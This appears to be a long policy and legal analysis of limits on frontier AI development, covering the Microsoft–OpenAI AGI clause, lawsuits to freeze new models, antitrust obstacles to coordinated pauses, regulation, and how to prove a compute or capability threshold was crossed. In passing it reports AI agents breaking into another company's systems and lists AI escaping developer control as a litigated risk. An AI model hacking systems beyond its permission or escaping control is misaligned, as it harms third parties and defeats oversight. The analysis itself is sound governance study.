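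The AGI clause might not have made AI development much safer. OpenAI could have declared AGI when its models were harmless, or kept quiet when they were dangerous. A clear date in 2032 at least lets both companies plan, and they can talk more honestly about what a model can do when no money depends on a declaration.

The case against the ban on Microsoft's own AGI work is similar. The ban restricted only Microsoft, while Google, Anthropic and others could still build the same technology. Microsoft could already sell OpenAI's most advanced models, so the ban mainly affected who did the research and who earned the money. If the ban protected OpenAI from a competitor, OpenAI was entitled to give up that protection.

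This defence works better for the AGI clause than for the ban. An untestable trigger is a bad safeguard whatever its purpose, but a ban on one well-funded developer has some effect even if others are free to build, because a new competitor bids for the same researchers and chips and may push its rivals to release models sooner. The effect may be small, but nobody has measured it, and the companies did not discuss it in April 2026 when they explained why the new terms suited them and their customers.

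### Telling adjustment from erosion

An amendment is a healthy adjustment, rather than the abandonment of a safeguard, if something else serves the limit's original purpose after the change. The amendment's text and the partners' stated reasons can be identical in both cases.

Suppose two companies cap the computation used in training because they expect larger models to be more dangerous, then find that tests measure the danger more accurately than model size. Replacing the cap with mandatory tests and a duty to stop when a model fails would adjust the limit, while deleting the cap because larger models are selling well would erode it. If the companies discovered that the danger was never real, they could drop the cap without replacing it, provided they could show what they had learned.

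By this test, ending the ban looks mostly like adjustment. The ban was apparently meant to protect OpenAI from competition by its partner. By 2025 OpenAI had other suppliers and far more revenue, and the compute thresholds still covered Microsoft models built with OpenAI's intellectual property. If OpenAI's directors also meant the ban to slow a race towards AGI, nothing in the published terms replaced it for that purpose.

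The case for healthy adjustment is weaker for the AGI clause, which was supposed to keep the most powerful technology out of a commercial partner's hands. The reported profit test of 2023 did not do this, because a system's earnings are a poor guide to whether Microsoft should control it. The "appropriate safety guardrails" of October 2025 might be a better safeguard than the clause, but the companies have not published what the guardrails require, who checks them or what happens if Microsoft ignores them.

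## The case that limits fail because the public is not a party

If Microsoft ignored the safety guardrails it accepted in October 2025, OpenAI could object under the contract or agree to waive them. People whom a misused model might harm have no say in either decision. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not parties to a deal. On the externality view, such effects explain the failure of development limits better than vague wording or hold-up does. Two companies that bargain well protect the public only where its interests happen to match their own.

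### Why outsiders cannot buy the limit back

In the earlier buy-out example, two companies gained $30 million by lifting a limit and did $100 million of harm to outsiders. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people in the outsiders' position would pay to prevent the harm. The outsiders in the example would offer a little more than $30 million, and the companies would keep the limit.

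Suppose the harm falls on a million people who would lose $100 each. If each paid $31 to keep the limit, they would raise $31 million and each would be $69 better off. But anyone who refuses to pay gets the same protection as long as the others pay, and one person's $31 has almost no effect on the total. If only a tenth contribute, the fund reaches $3.1 million and the companies lift the limit. The public would also have to know that the companies were negotiating, and it first saw the 2019 Microsoft–OpenAI contract seven years after the companies signed it.

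Paying companies not to build also gives other companies a reason to threaten to build. A law requiring outsiders' consent could avoid that problem. The companies could not then afford to lift the limit, because they would have only $30 million to offer against $100 million of harm. If the harm were only $5 million, or $5 a person, the companies could compensate everyone and keep $25 million, but one person could hold up the project by demanding $10 million. A single representative with the power to refuse, such as a regulator, avoids both problems if it weighs the harm honestly.

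Outsiders can also gain when a limit disappears. Bryant and other consumers filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2025) against Microsoft on 13 October 2025, claiming that its agreement with OpenAI was anticompetitive. Fifteen days later Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, although the companies' announcement did not link the change to the lawsuit. An outsider with a veto would have to choose between consumers like these, who wanted fewer restrictions on OpenAI, and people worried about dangerous AI, who may want more.

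### Who may sue

Most people whom a development limit protects cannot enforce it because they are not its intended beneficiaries, and California's test for who counts as one is strict. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let an employee sue the payroll company that her employer had hired. Under the court's test, benefiting the outsider must have been a motivating purpose of the contract, and letting the outsider sue must fit the signatories' reasonable expectations. An outsider's suit over the AGI clause would probably fail this test. OpenAI could plausibly say that it wrote the clause for humanity's benefit, but Microsoft could reply that it never expected strangers to sue over its licence.

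Charity law is another way to enforce limits, because a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. Its beneficiaries are usually too numerous to sue, so American states have their attorneys general enforce this duty. Attorneys general also examined OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. A donor who has made an outright gift usually cannot sue over how the charity uses it, but the Uniform Trust Code, which many states have adopted, lets a person who creates a charitable trust enforce it.

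### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI as such a donor. He claimed that his $38 million had created a charitable trust. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching the trust and enriching themselves by building a business on the nonprofit's work, and Microsoft of helping them. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation if he had won. Musk also wanted the judge to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit business.

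OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated the money without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and begun selling the Picassos.

After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. The limit for a charitable trust claim was three years, and Musk had filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so a claim that arose before August 2021 was too late. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that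 it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019.

Filing deadlines are a serious obstacle for any outsider who wants to enforce a limit that erodes in stages. A donor who sued in 2019, when OpenAI still capped its investors' returns, would have struggled to show that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose, but one who waits until the last protection is gone may find that the deadline ran from the first change. These deadlines often depend on when the plaintiff should have noticed the breach, which is hard to judge when amendments are private. Microsoft's March 2021 investment, for example, was not disclosed until 2023.

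The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult. She had left the timing to the jury as a dispute of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

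Musk sought money, dismissals and a change of corporate structure, so a victory for him would not have limited what OpenAI could train. He also had a commercial interest in the outcome, having launched the AI company xAI about a year and a half before he sued. OpenAI argued that he had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business, but Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors never reached that defence. Few donors without such an interest could afford a case of this size. A private plaintiff can also settle, and the settlement may be another buy-out that leaves the rest of the public with nothing.

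### Suits to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking an order to stop them developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits relied on California's unfair competition law, not on any company's contract or charter. They accuse the companies of breaking that law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

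Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems;
- the development of AGI or superintelligence;
- the deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers;
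- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also had to show they had a right to sue. Since 2004, California has allowed a private party to use this law only if it has lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet that requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits therefore say they had to divert resources from other planned work. Federal courts are stricter, which may be why the nonprofits chose a state court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a group does not gain the right to sue merely by spending money to oppose a policy.

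The plaintiffs' best evidence is about hacking, because OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems in July 2026. But an order based on that incident might only require OpenAI to isolate its tests better. To freeze development, the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that building a more capable model is itself unlawful, even though no legislature has prohibited it. They quote the companies' executives about the danger, including Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". These statements help show that the companies knew of a risk, but not that taking it is illegal. By mid-November the judge had not ruled and the companies had not filed a response.

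Public officials do not have to prove their own loss in the same way. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. He alleges in the complaint that Altman "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment" of ChatGPT in Florida. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites Reuters, OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards.

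That pause is the best evidence so far that an outsider can affect what a company builds, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI was also under pressure from its own employees and from the July hacking incident. No court ordered the pause, so the company could decide for itself when the new safeguards were good enough.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Competing developers could promise one another to slow down, but that would raise the same antitrust problem as a contract based on OpenAI's charter promise. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* describes the two main methods courts use to judge such agreements. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh a restraint's benefits to competition against its harm. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements, such as price-fixing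 between rivals, without hearing a justification. An agreement between rivals to restrict output usually falls under the per se rule.

The potential antitrust damages are large. Suppose several companies agree to delay their next models by six months, and the better models would have been worth an extra $1 a month to each of 100 million subscribers. The subscribers lose $600 million. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their loss, so the companies could owe $1.8 billion.

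Safety is a poor defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered an ethics rule that barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and design buildings and bridges that could kill people. The court rejected "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", and said an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

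AI developers who argue that competition makes them release models too quickly would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers. They could distinguish their case on the ground that a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product, whereas an engineer's client chooses between bids. But a bridge collapse can also kill strangers, and the court still left the decision to Congress.

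The plaintiffs in the case filed against the AI companies in September rely on public statements that Stan describes, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Two days after Amodei's essay on the need for a waiver, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the reply as an acceptance. Their argument is weak because working together on safety does not necessarily mean agreeing to slow products down. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes the work as steps to address safety issues.

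Competitors have more freedom to share tests and technical standards, which courts generally judge under the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 lets companies that notify the government of a joint research venture avoid triple damages. Companies may also lobby together for a law, because antitrust law largely exempts joint petitions to government.

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined 14 kinds of cooperation between AI developers, mainly under European competition law. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and notify the others, who would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. It considered arranging this through public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement, and identified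 competition law as a particular obstacle. A shared auditor might not remove that obstacle, because courts can treat rivals who coordinate through an intermediary as having agreed with each other. If a statute orders each company to pause, the companies do not need an agreement.

### The testing agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to write a much milder contract in 2026. They had tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they later came close to a formal deal. According to a summary of the proposed terms by Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news service, the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have tested the other's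 released models, but not unreleased ones, and promised not to keep the other's data.

The evidence that the deal collapsed is weaker than the evidence that the companies discussed it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting, according to which the companies reached the contracting stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan suggests possible reasons. A tester could learn a competitor's weaknesses, or use a strong model's answers to train a cheaper one (distillation). A competitor's written warning could also become evidence in court if the company that received it released the model anyway and the model caused harm.

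Distillation seems the less likely explanation, because the proposal covered only models that paying customers could already use. Fear of liability fits the proposed terms better, because a competitor's warning would give a company a legal reason to fix the problem, and refusing testing would avoid both. Neither company has confirmed any of this. If the reports are right, the two failed to agree on a contract that would have let each keep building whatever it liked. A contract requiring either to stop building would be harder to agree on and riskier under antitrust law.

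### Putting public power behind a limit

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The government could then help to slow several companies and countries at once, which no employee or company can do alone.

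In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed requiring frontier companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block a risky training run, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

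Private contracts lack the power to block training. If a regulator can refuse permission, two companies cannot get around the refusal by amending their contract, however much they would gain. The waiting period would also bind every covered company by law, so none would need a competitor's promise to wait.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI in general, is much weaker. President Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before the standards exist. The public may learn more from the audits about how the companies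 manage risk, but the published commitments do not let the auditors or the government stop a training run.

### Objections to public limits

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture means that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit, for example by making it expensive for new companies to compete. The suspicion has some basis. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies were lobbying to make lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI comply with government rules too.

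Fixed compliance costs give large developers an advantage. If audits cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.25% of it on audits, while one with $500 million spends 10%. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers or basing fees on company size.

A waiting period has nearly the opposite effect, because it applies first to the company with the strongest model and competitors can catch up in the meantime. This part of Amodei's plan is therefore harder to explain as an attempt to protect market leaders. Lobbying for limits that also cover companies further behind has an innocent explanation too, because a limit that applies only to the leaders gives everyone else a reason to ignore the danger.

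Foreign competition is the more difficult objection. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a foreign one and must wait 90 days before building each new generation of models. If the foreign company does not wait, two pauses use up nearly all of the lead. Supporters of public limits can reply that the leader's models help competitors catch up, so a pause may slow both, but how much is uncertain. The letter's signatories asked for an international effort, which would address the objection directly but requires agreement among governments that distrust each other. Private contracts do no better, since the ban on Microsoft did not restrain foreign companies either.

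Governments also change their minds. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and says it will not build dams to protect them. Once people live there, the government would rather build the dams than let the houses flood. People expect this and build anyway. Similarly, a government might threaten to block a model that poses serious risks, then relent once hospitals rely on the developer's earlier models and the developer has spent $10 billion on data centres. It may also want the model for its own armed forces.

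Requiring permission before the money is spent makes the threat to stop a project more believable, because stopping costs less then. Two companies can also amend a contract in private, whereas Congress can change a statute only by passing another law, which the public can read. Swenson notes that Trump had encouraged the companies to police themselves, and that the Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterm elections might lead Congress to regulate. A statute can outlast the Congress that passed it, because repeal needs both chambers and usually the president's signature.

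Congress could also give outsiders the right to sue, which contracts deny them. The Clean Air Act allows citizens to sue polluters who break emission limits, and to sue the Environmental Protection Agency if it fails to perform certain duties. An AI statute with a similar provision would let a group such as Public Citizen sue when a regulator stopped enforcing a limit. Federal courts would still require the group to show an injury, which is harder for people who fear a future accident than for people who breathe polluted air.

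## Can anyone tell when a capability threshold has been crossed?

A regulator who wants to stop a company at a capability threshold, or a partner who wants to enforce a promise tied to one, must prove that the company has reached it. The design view depends on such proof more than the other three views do. Careful drafting might work if someone can prove that a trigger has occurred. Otherwise, the party with more bargaining power will probably decide when the limit begins.

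Microsoft and OpenAI used five kinds of trigger between 2019 and 2026.

| Trigger | Who can observe it | Who can prove it | How a party can game it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability description | Anyone who uses the system, though users may disagree | Nobody, without a more detailed definition | Interpret the words in its own favour | Slowly, but people change their minds about what the words mean |
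| Profit figure | The company and its auditors | An accountant, for past profits | Move spending from one year to another | Quickly, if prices, competition or ownership change |
| Compute threshold | The developer and whoever runs its computers | An auditor with access to the records | Leave part of the work out of the total | Within a few years, as training becomes more efficient |
| Expert panel | The panel, from what the company shows it | Anyone with a copy of the panel's decision | Influence who sits on it, withhold results or never consult it | Slowly, if the members can update their tests |
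| Calendar date | Everybody | Everybody | Hurry or delay work around the date | The date stays clear but may come too early or too late |

### Most economically valuable work

A frontier model of late 2026 can write software, draft contracts and operate a computer for hours, but it cannot lay bricks or nurse a patient. Suppose an economy spends $100 on all work, including $40 on work done on computers, and the model outperforms people at $30 worth of that computer work. A judge who counts all work finds that the model outperforms people at 30% of it and has not reached AGI. Another judge, who thinks the definition of AGI covers only work that software could do, finds that the model outperforms people at 75% of it and has reached AGI.

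They could also disagree about which humans the model has to outperform, since it may beat the average programmer but lose to the best. One might call a model "highly autonomous" if it works alone for a day, while the other might require it to run a project for a year. The 2019 contract referred to "a system", so they would have to decide whether a thousand copies of a model working together count as one system.

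The 2019 contract avoided these questions by leaving the decision to OpenAI's board. Microsoft could easily have proved that the board had voted, even though it could not have proved whether AGI existed. It would have had only a limited remedy against an unreasonable vote. A Delaware court may require a party with discretion over a central part of a contract to use it reasonably and in good faith, according to the summary of the law published with LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. A board that sincerely held one of several defensible views of AGI would probably have met that standard.

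### A hundred billion dollars of profit

The reported profit test of 2023 looks much easier to prove, but the account that Willison quotes from The Information refers to systems with "the ability to generate" those profits. An accountant can certify past profits, but judging an ability to earn them requires a forecast. If a product earns $12 billion a year and is expected to keep doing so, its total profits would pass $100 billion in its ninth year. Judges could disagree about whether the system already has the ability or must earn the money first.

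A company can also change its profit without changing its technology. Suppose it has $60 billion in revenue and spends $30 billion on running its models and $35 billion on research, so it loses $5 billion. If it cuts research to $10 billion, it earns $20 billion with the same models. Profits may also fall as technology improves, because competition between several companies with better models can push prices down for all of them.

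The reports also differ on how the test worked in the contract. According to The Information, AGI would count as achieved "only when" the systems could earn that much. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes a declaration by the board and the profit threshold as alternatives, either of which could end Microsoft's access to later models. Under the second version, but not the first, the board could have declared AGI while profits were low.

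The Information reported that the threshold equalled the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive. In October 2025, Microsoft exchanged its capped return for shares with no cap on their return. If the contract defined the threshold by reference to the caps rather than as a fixed sum, the parties could no longer have calculated it without a further agreement.

### Counting computation

Lawmakers have preferred compute thresholds because a developer can measure computation while it trains a model, before anyone knows what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report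 models above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 adopted the same figure that September. These measures impose duties on developers above the threshold, such as reporting to the government or publishing how they manage risk, but don't cap the size of a model.

Frontier developers passed both figures long ago. A company that runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, at 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, performs about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is five times the California threshold and 50 times the European one. Most developers no longer publish their totals, so outsiders have to estimate them from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

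Two judges would therefore agree about the largest models of 2026 but disagree about smaller ones near the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a model's main training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The total is over 10²⁶, but the main run alone is under it. California's law requires developers to count both. A contract that limits "training compute" without defining it leaves room for argument about whether to count reinforcement learning, failed runs, or the training of a larger model whose answers the smaller one learned from.

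The thresholds that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property "to develop AGI". To enforce them, OpenAI would also have had to prove that Microsoft had used the property and was trying to build AGI rather than an ordinary commercial model.

### How a compute limit goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. Suppose two companies agree on a cap of 10²⁶ operations because they are worried about a model that would take 8 × 10²⁶. After three halvings, or two years, either company could build that model without breaking the cap. The estimate is uncertain, and the cap would last 15 months if the halving time is five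 months, or three and a half years if it is 14 months.

A developer can also distil a small model from a large one, or let a model use more computation on each question after training. Both can raise performance while adding little to the total the cap covers.

As competitors' models grow, the cap puts the bound company at a greater disadvantage each year and does less to keep dangerous models from being built. This makes it an obvious candidate for renegotiation.

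The remedy is to revise the number. The European Commission can amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definition every year from 2027. Two companies could schedule revisions in their contract, for example by halving the cap every eight months. But if efficiency improved more slowly than they expected, the cap would soon forbid models that nobody considered dangerous.

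### Asking experts

An expert panel lets a contract depend on a capability threshold that nobody could prove in court had been crossed, because the court only has to read the panel's decision. Its weakness is that someone has to bring the question to the panel first. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, the panel agreed in October 2025 would have had nothing to review.

Experts may also agree with whoever hires them. In a dispute over a drug company that the pharmaceutical firm Alexion had bought, the two sides' technical experts "diverged along party lines" on whether the seller had followed good manufacturing practice when making batches of an antibody drug, according to Zurn (2026). The judge, Morgan Zurn, appointed an independent expert, Robert Sharpnack, who reported in June 2025 that the manufacturers had made several unapproved changes to their process. The sellers then argued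 that Sharpnack lacked expertise in such drugs and had used a flawed method. Zurn ruled eleven months after the report.

That dispute concerned a product that already existed, an industry with detailed rules, and about $12 million. An AGI panel would have had no such rules to follow and far more money at stake. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published who would have sat on the panel, who would have chosen them, or what test they would have applied to a declaration of AGI.

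### A date in the calendar

A calendar date leaves little room for dispute. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, so judges would disagree only about marginal cases, such as a model that OpenAI finishes in December 2032 and releases the following month.

But a date has no connection with what AI can do. A ban that expires in 2030 may end just as the technology becomes dangerous, or continue for years after tests have shown it to be safe. A clear date also doesn't keep the parties from renegotiating. The ban on Microsoft's AGI work reportedly ran until 2030, but Microsoft and OpenAI ended it in 2025.

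### Johnson & Johnson and the surgical robots

Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, often have to interpret vague contract terms with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. When a large company buys a small one with an unproven product, part of the price may be an earnout, a payment due only if the product reaches a stated milestone. The seller depends on the buyer to develop the product, so the buyer promises to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to do so.

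Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in April 2019 for $3.4 billion and up to $2.35 billion more in earnouts. The earnouts depended on ten milestones, eight for approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two for sales. Johnson & Johnson promised the effort it usually gave to its own "priority medical device products" of similar potential. The contract listed ten factors it could consider, including safety, competition and expected profit, but barred it from considering the cost of the earnouts when making decisions about the business.

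None of the milestones was met. The trial judge, Lori Will, found that Johnson & Johnson had put the main Auris robot, iPlatform, into a contest against Johnson & Johnson's own robot, Verb. More than 80 Auris employees left their development work to prepare for it. iPlatform won. Johnson & Johnson then merged the two projects and moved over 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team, although its own forecast showed a year's delay. In an email about the merged project's value, Johnson & Johnson's chief financial officer pointed to "what will also happen with [the] contingent payment". In September 2024 Will awarded the former shareholders more than $1 billion.

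On 12 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of that ruling. Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* explains that the company argued the ten factors let it reduce its efforts whenever its business judgment favoured doing so. The court held that the company could only "choose among reasonable paths" to the milestones. Although "priority" may be a vague word, both parties knew that one other device, an orthopaedic robot called Velys, met the description, so the judges could compare how Johnson & Johnson had treated the two.

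Johnson & Johnson won on the contract's more precise language. The milestones required clearance through "510(k)", a quick route for devices that resemble an approved one. After the sale, the FDA decided that iPlatform needed a more thorough review called De Novo. Will had held that the company should have pursued the first milestone through De Novo, because both sides would have wanted that. The Supreme Court disagreed because the parties had written "510(k)", could have foreseen the change and had left that risk with the sellers. *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, by Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, attributes about $300 million of the award to that milestone. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders, reports a final judgment of about $811 million on 26 January.

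A compute threshold resembles the contract term "510(k)". If training becomes more efficient and the cap stops working, a Delaware court is unlikely to lower the number, because the parties could have foreseen the improvement and provided for it.

### Alexion and the meaning of "as evidenced by"

Alexion agreed in 2018 to buy Syntimmune, which was developing an antibody drug for autoimmune diseases, for $400 million plus up to $800 million in earnouts. It promised that for seven years it would make the efforts that biopharmaceutical companies of similar size typically make for similar products. Johnson & Johnson's contract had instead used the company's own practice as the standard.

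The first milestone was a successful early trial, worth $130 million, and the contract defined success by five criteria. One required that patients' immune reactions to the drug have no meaningful impact on its behaviour in the body "as evidenced by total IgG reduction". IgG is the type of antibody the drug was meant to lower. The trial data showed that IgG had fallen, but that the drug was building up in patients' bodies for unknown reasons. Alexion wanted the court to consider the build-up as well.

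In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Zurn, 2024), the judge held the parties to the single measure they had chosen, while accepting that it might not be the most useful one. An earlier draft by Alexion's lawyers had read "including total IgG reduction", which would have allowed other evidence, but the sellers rejected that wording.

The ruling also shows how a party that runs the tests can influence the evidence. In August 2022 Alexion's own trial report stated that immune reactions had "no impact" on the drug's levels or effects, almost repeating the contract. In May 2023, less than two months before the case went to trial, Alexion issued a new version that replaced "impact" with "reduction". Zurn gave the new version no weight. An AI developer that tests its own models against a contractual threshold could influence the evidence in similar ways,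 and the other party would need the original results to notice.

Alexion cancelled the drug in December 2021, five months after AstraZeneca, a larger company, bought Alexion. Zurn found that the drug's prospects had not materially changed in those months and that Alexion was trying to deliver the $500 million in yearly savings that AstraZeneca had promised. As Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million for Breach* (2025) explains, a typical company developing a similar drug would not have had that reason to stop.

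To calculate damages, Zurn (2025) multiplied each remaining payment by the chance of earning it. Before any discount for delay, a $150 million payment is worth $45 million at a 30% chance of success and $15 million at a 10% chance. Alexion had cut its estimates to about 10% shortly before cancelling the drug, but Zurn used its earlier, higher ones. The award came to $180.9 million on top of the $130 million. In August 2026 Zurn was still deciding how to calculate interest before a final judgment, and a losing party would normally appeal only after that judgment.

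Sellers sometimes lose such cases. In March 2026 another Delaware judge found that the drug company Astellas did not owe $115 million in milestone payments (Pierson Ferdinand, *Court Of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated To Pay $115 Million*, 2026).

The Auris and Alexion rulings suggest that judges can apply a vague standard if they can compare the company's conduct with something and read its internal documents. A contract could similarly require an AI company to take the precautions a typical developer would. That standard would weaken if the whole industry became less careful.

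The rulings are less encouraging about remedies. Both courts ordered payment years after the buyer broke its promise. That suits a seller who wanted money, but someone trying to stop a company from building a dangerous model would need a decision before the company trained it.

### Exxon, Hess and a merger in Guyana

The parties may also disagree about whether the trigger has occurred even when they agree on every fact. ExxonMobil held 45% of the Stabroek oil block off Guyana, the American company Hess held 30%, and the Chinese state company CNOOC held 25%. Their joint operating agreement gave them a right of first refusal, which let them buy a partner's stake before an outsider could. In October 2023 Chevron agreed to buy all of Hess for $53 billion.

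Exxon argued that the merger changed who controlled the stake and therefore triggered the right. Chevron and Hess replied that the right covered only a sale of the stake itself, and that Hess would still own the stake after the merger. Fortune (2025) reports that Chevron and Hess had not settled the point with Exxon before they announced the deal, and that Exxon filed for arbitration in March 2024 after private talks made little progress.

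In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled for Chevron and Hess (Oil & Gas Journal, *Arbitrator rules in favor of Chevron, Hess in Guyana dispute with ExxonMobil*, 2025). Chevron had been confident enough to buy 5% of Hess's shares on the open market in the first quarter of that year, Argus Media reported. Exxon said it still disagreed with the interpretation but accepted the outcome (World Oil, *Exxon responds to Guyana arbitration ruling*, 2025).

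In this case, experienced companies disagreed over an ordinary legal term, and the arbitration took 16 months. The oil stayed in the ground or kept flowing at much the same rate during that time, whereas an AI developer could have trained and released a new generation of models.

### The case for leaving a trigger vague

A vague trigger can still be a sensible choice. When buyers and sellers disagree about the future, an earnout can bridge the gap in valuation by deferring part of the price (Hu, Kupiec and colleagues, *Delaware Court of Chancery Finds Buyer Failed to Use Commercially Reasonable Efforts*).

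The AGI clause worked in a similar way. Suppose that in 2019 Microsoft saw a 1% chance of AGI during the contract and expected losing access to cost it $10 billion. The clause then had an expected cost to Microsoft of $100 million. If OpenAI put the chance at 30% and valued control of the technology at $10 billion, the clause was worth $3 billion to OpenAI. Both could gain from it because they disagreed about how likely AGI was. Trying to agree on an exact definition might have prevented a deal, since OpenAI would have wanted a broad one and Microsoft a narrow one, and the dispute could have ended the talks.

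Drafting a precise term also costs money, and the dispute it is meant to prevent may never happen. If a reliable test for AGI would cost $5 million to draft and a later dispute would cost $300 million, a 1% chance of a dispute has an expected cost of $3 million, and the parties should leave the term vague. At a 10% chance, the expected cost is $30 million, and they should pay for the test. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow made a related argument in 1992, that precise rules are worth their drafting cost when the same situation will arise many times. But two companies would need to decide only once whether AGI had arrived.

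This argument is a better explanation of the 2019 wording than a reason to keep it. As the chance of AGI rose, the companies had more reason to define the term, and they did change the test in 2023 and 2025. But by then each knew roughly which definition would favour it, so agreeing on a neutral one was harder. A vague limit also suits companies that want credit for accepting a restriction with little risk that it will ever bind them. And when the companies weigh drafting costs, they count only their own losses, so they may choose a vaguer trigger than the public would want.

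### Evidence that would settle the question

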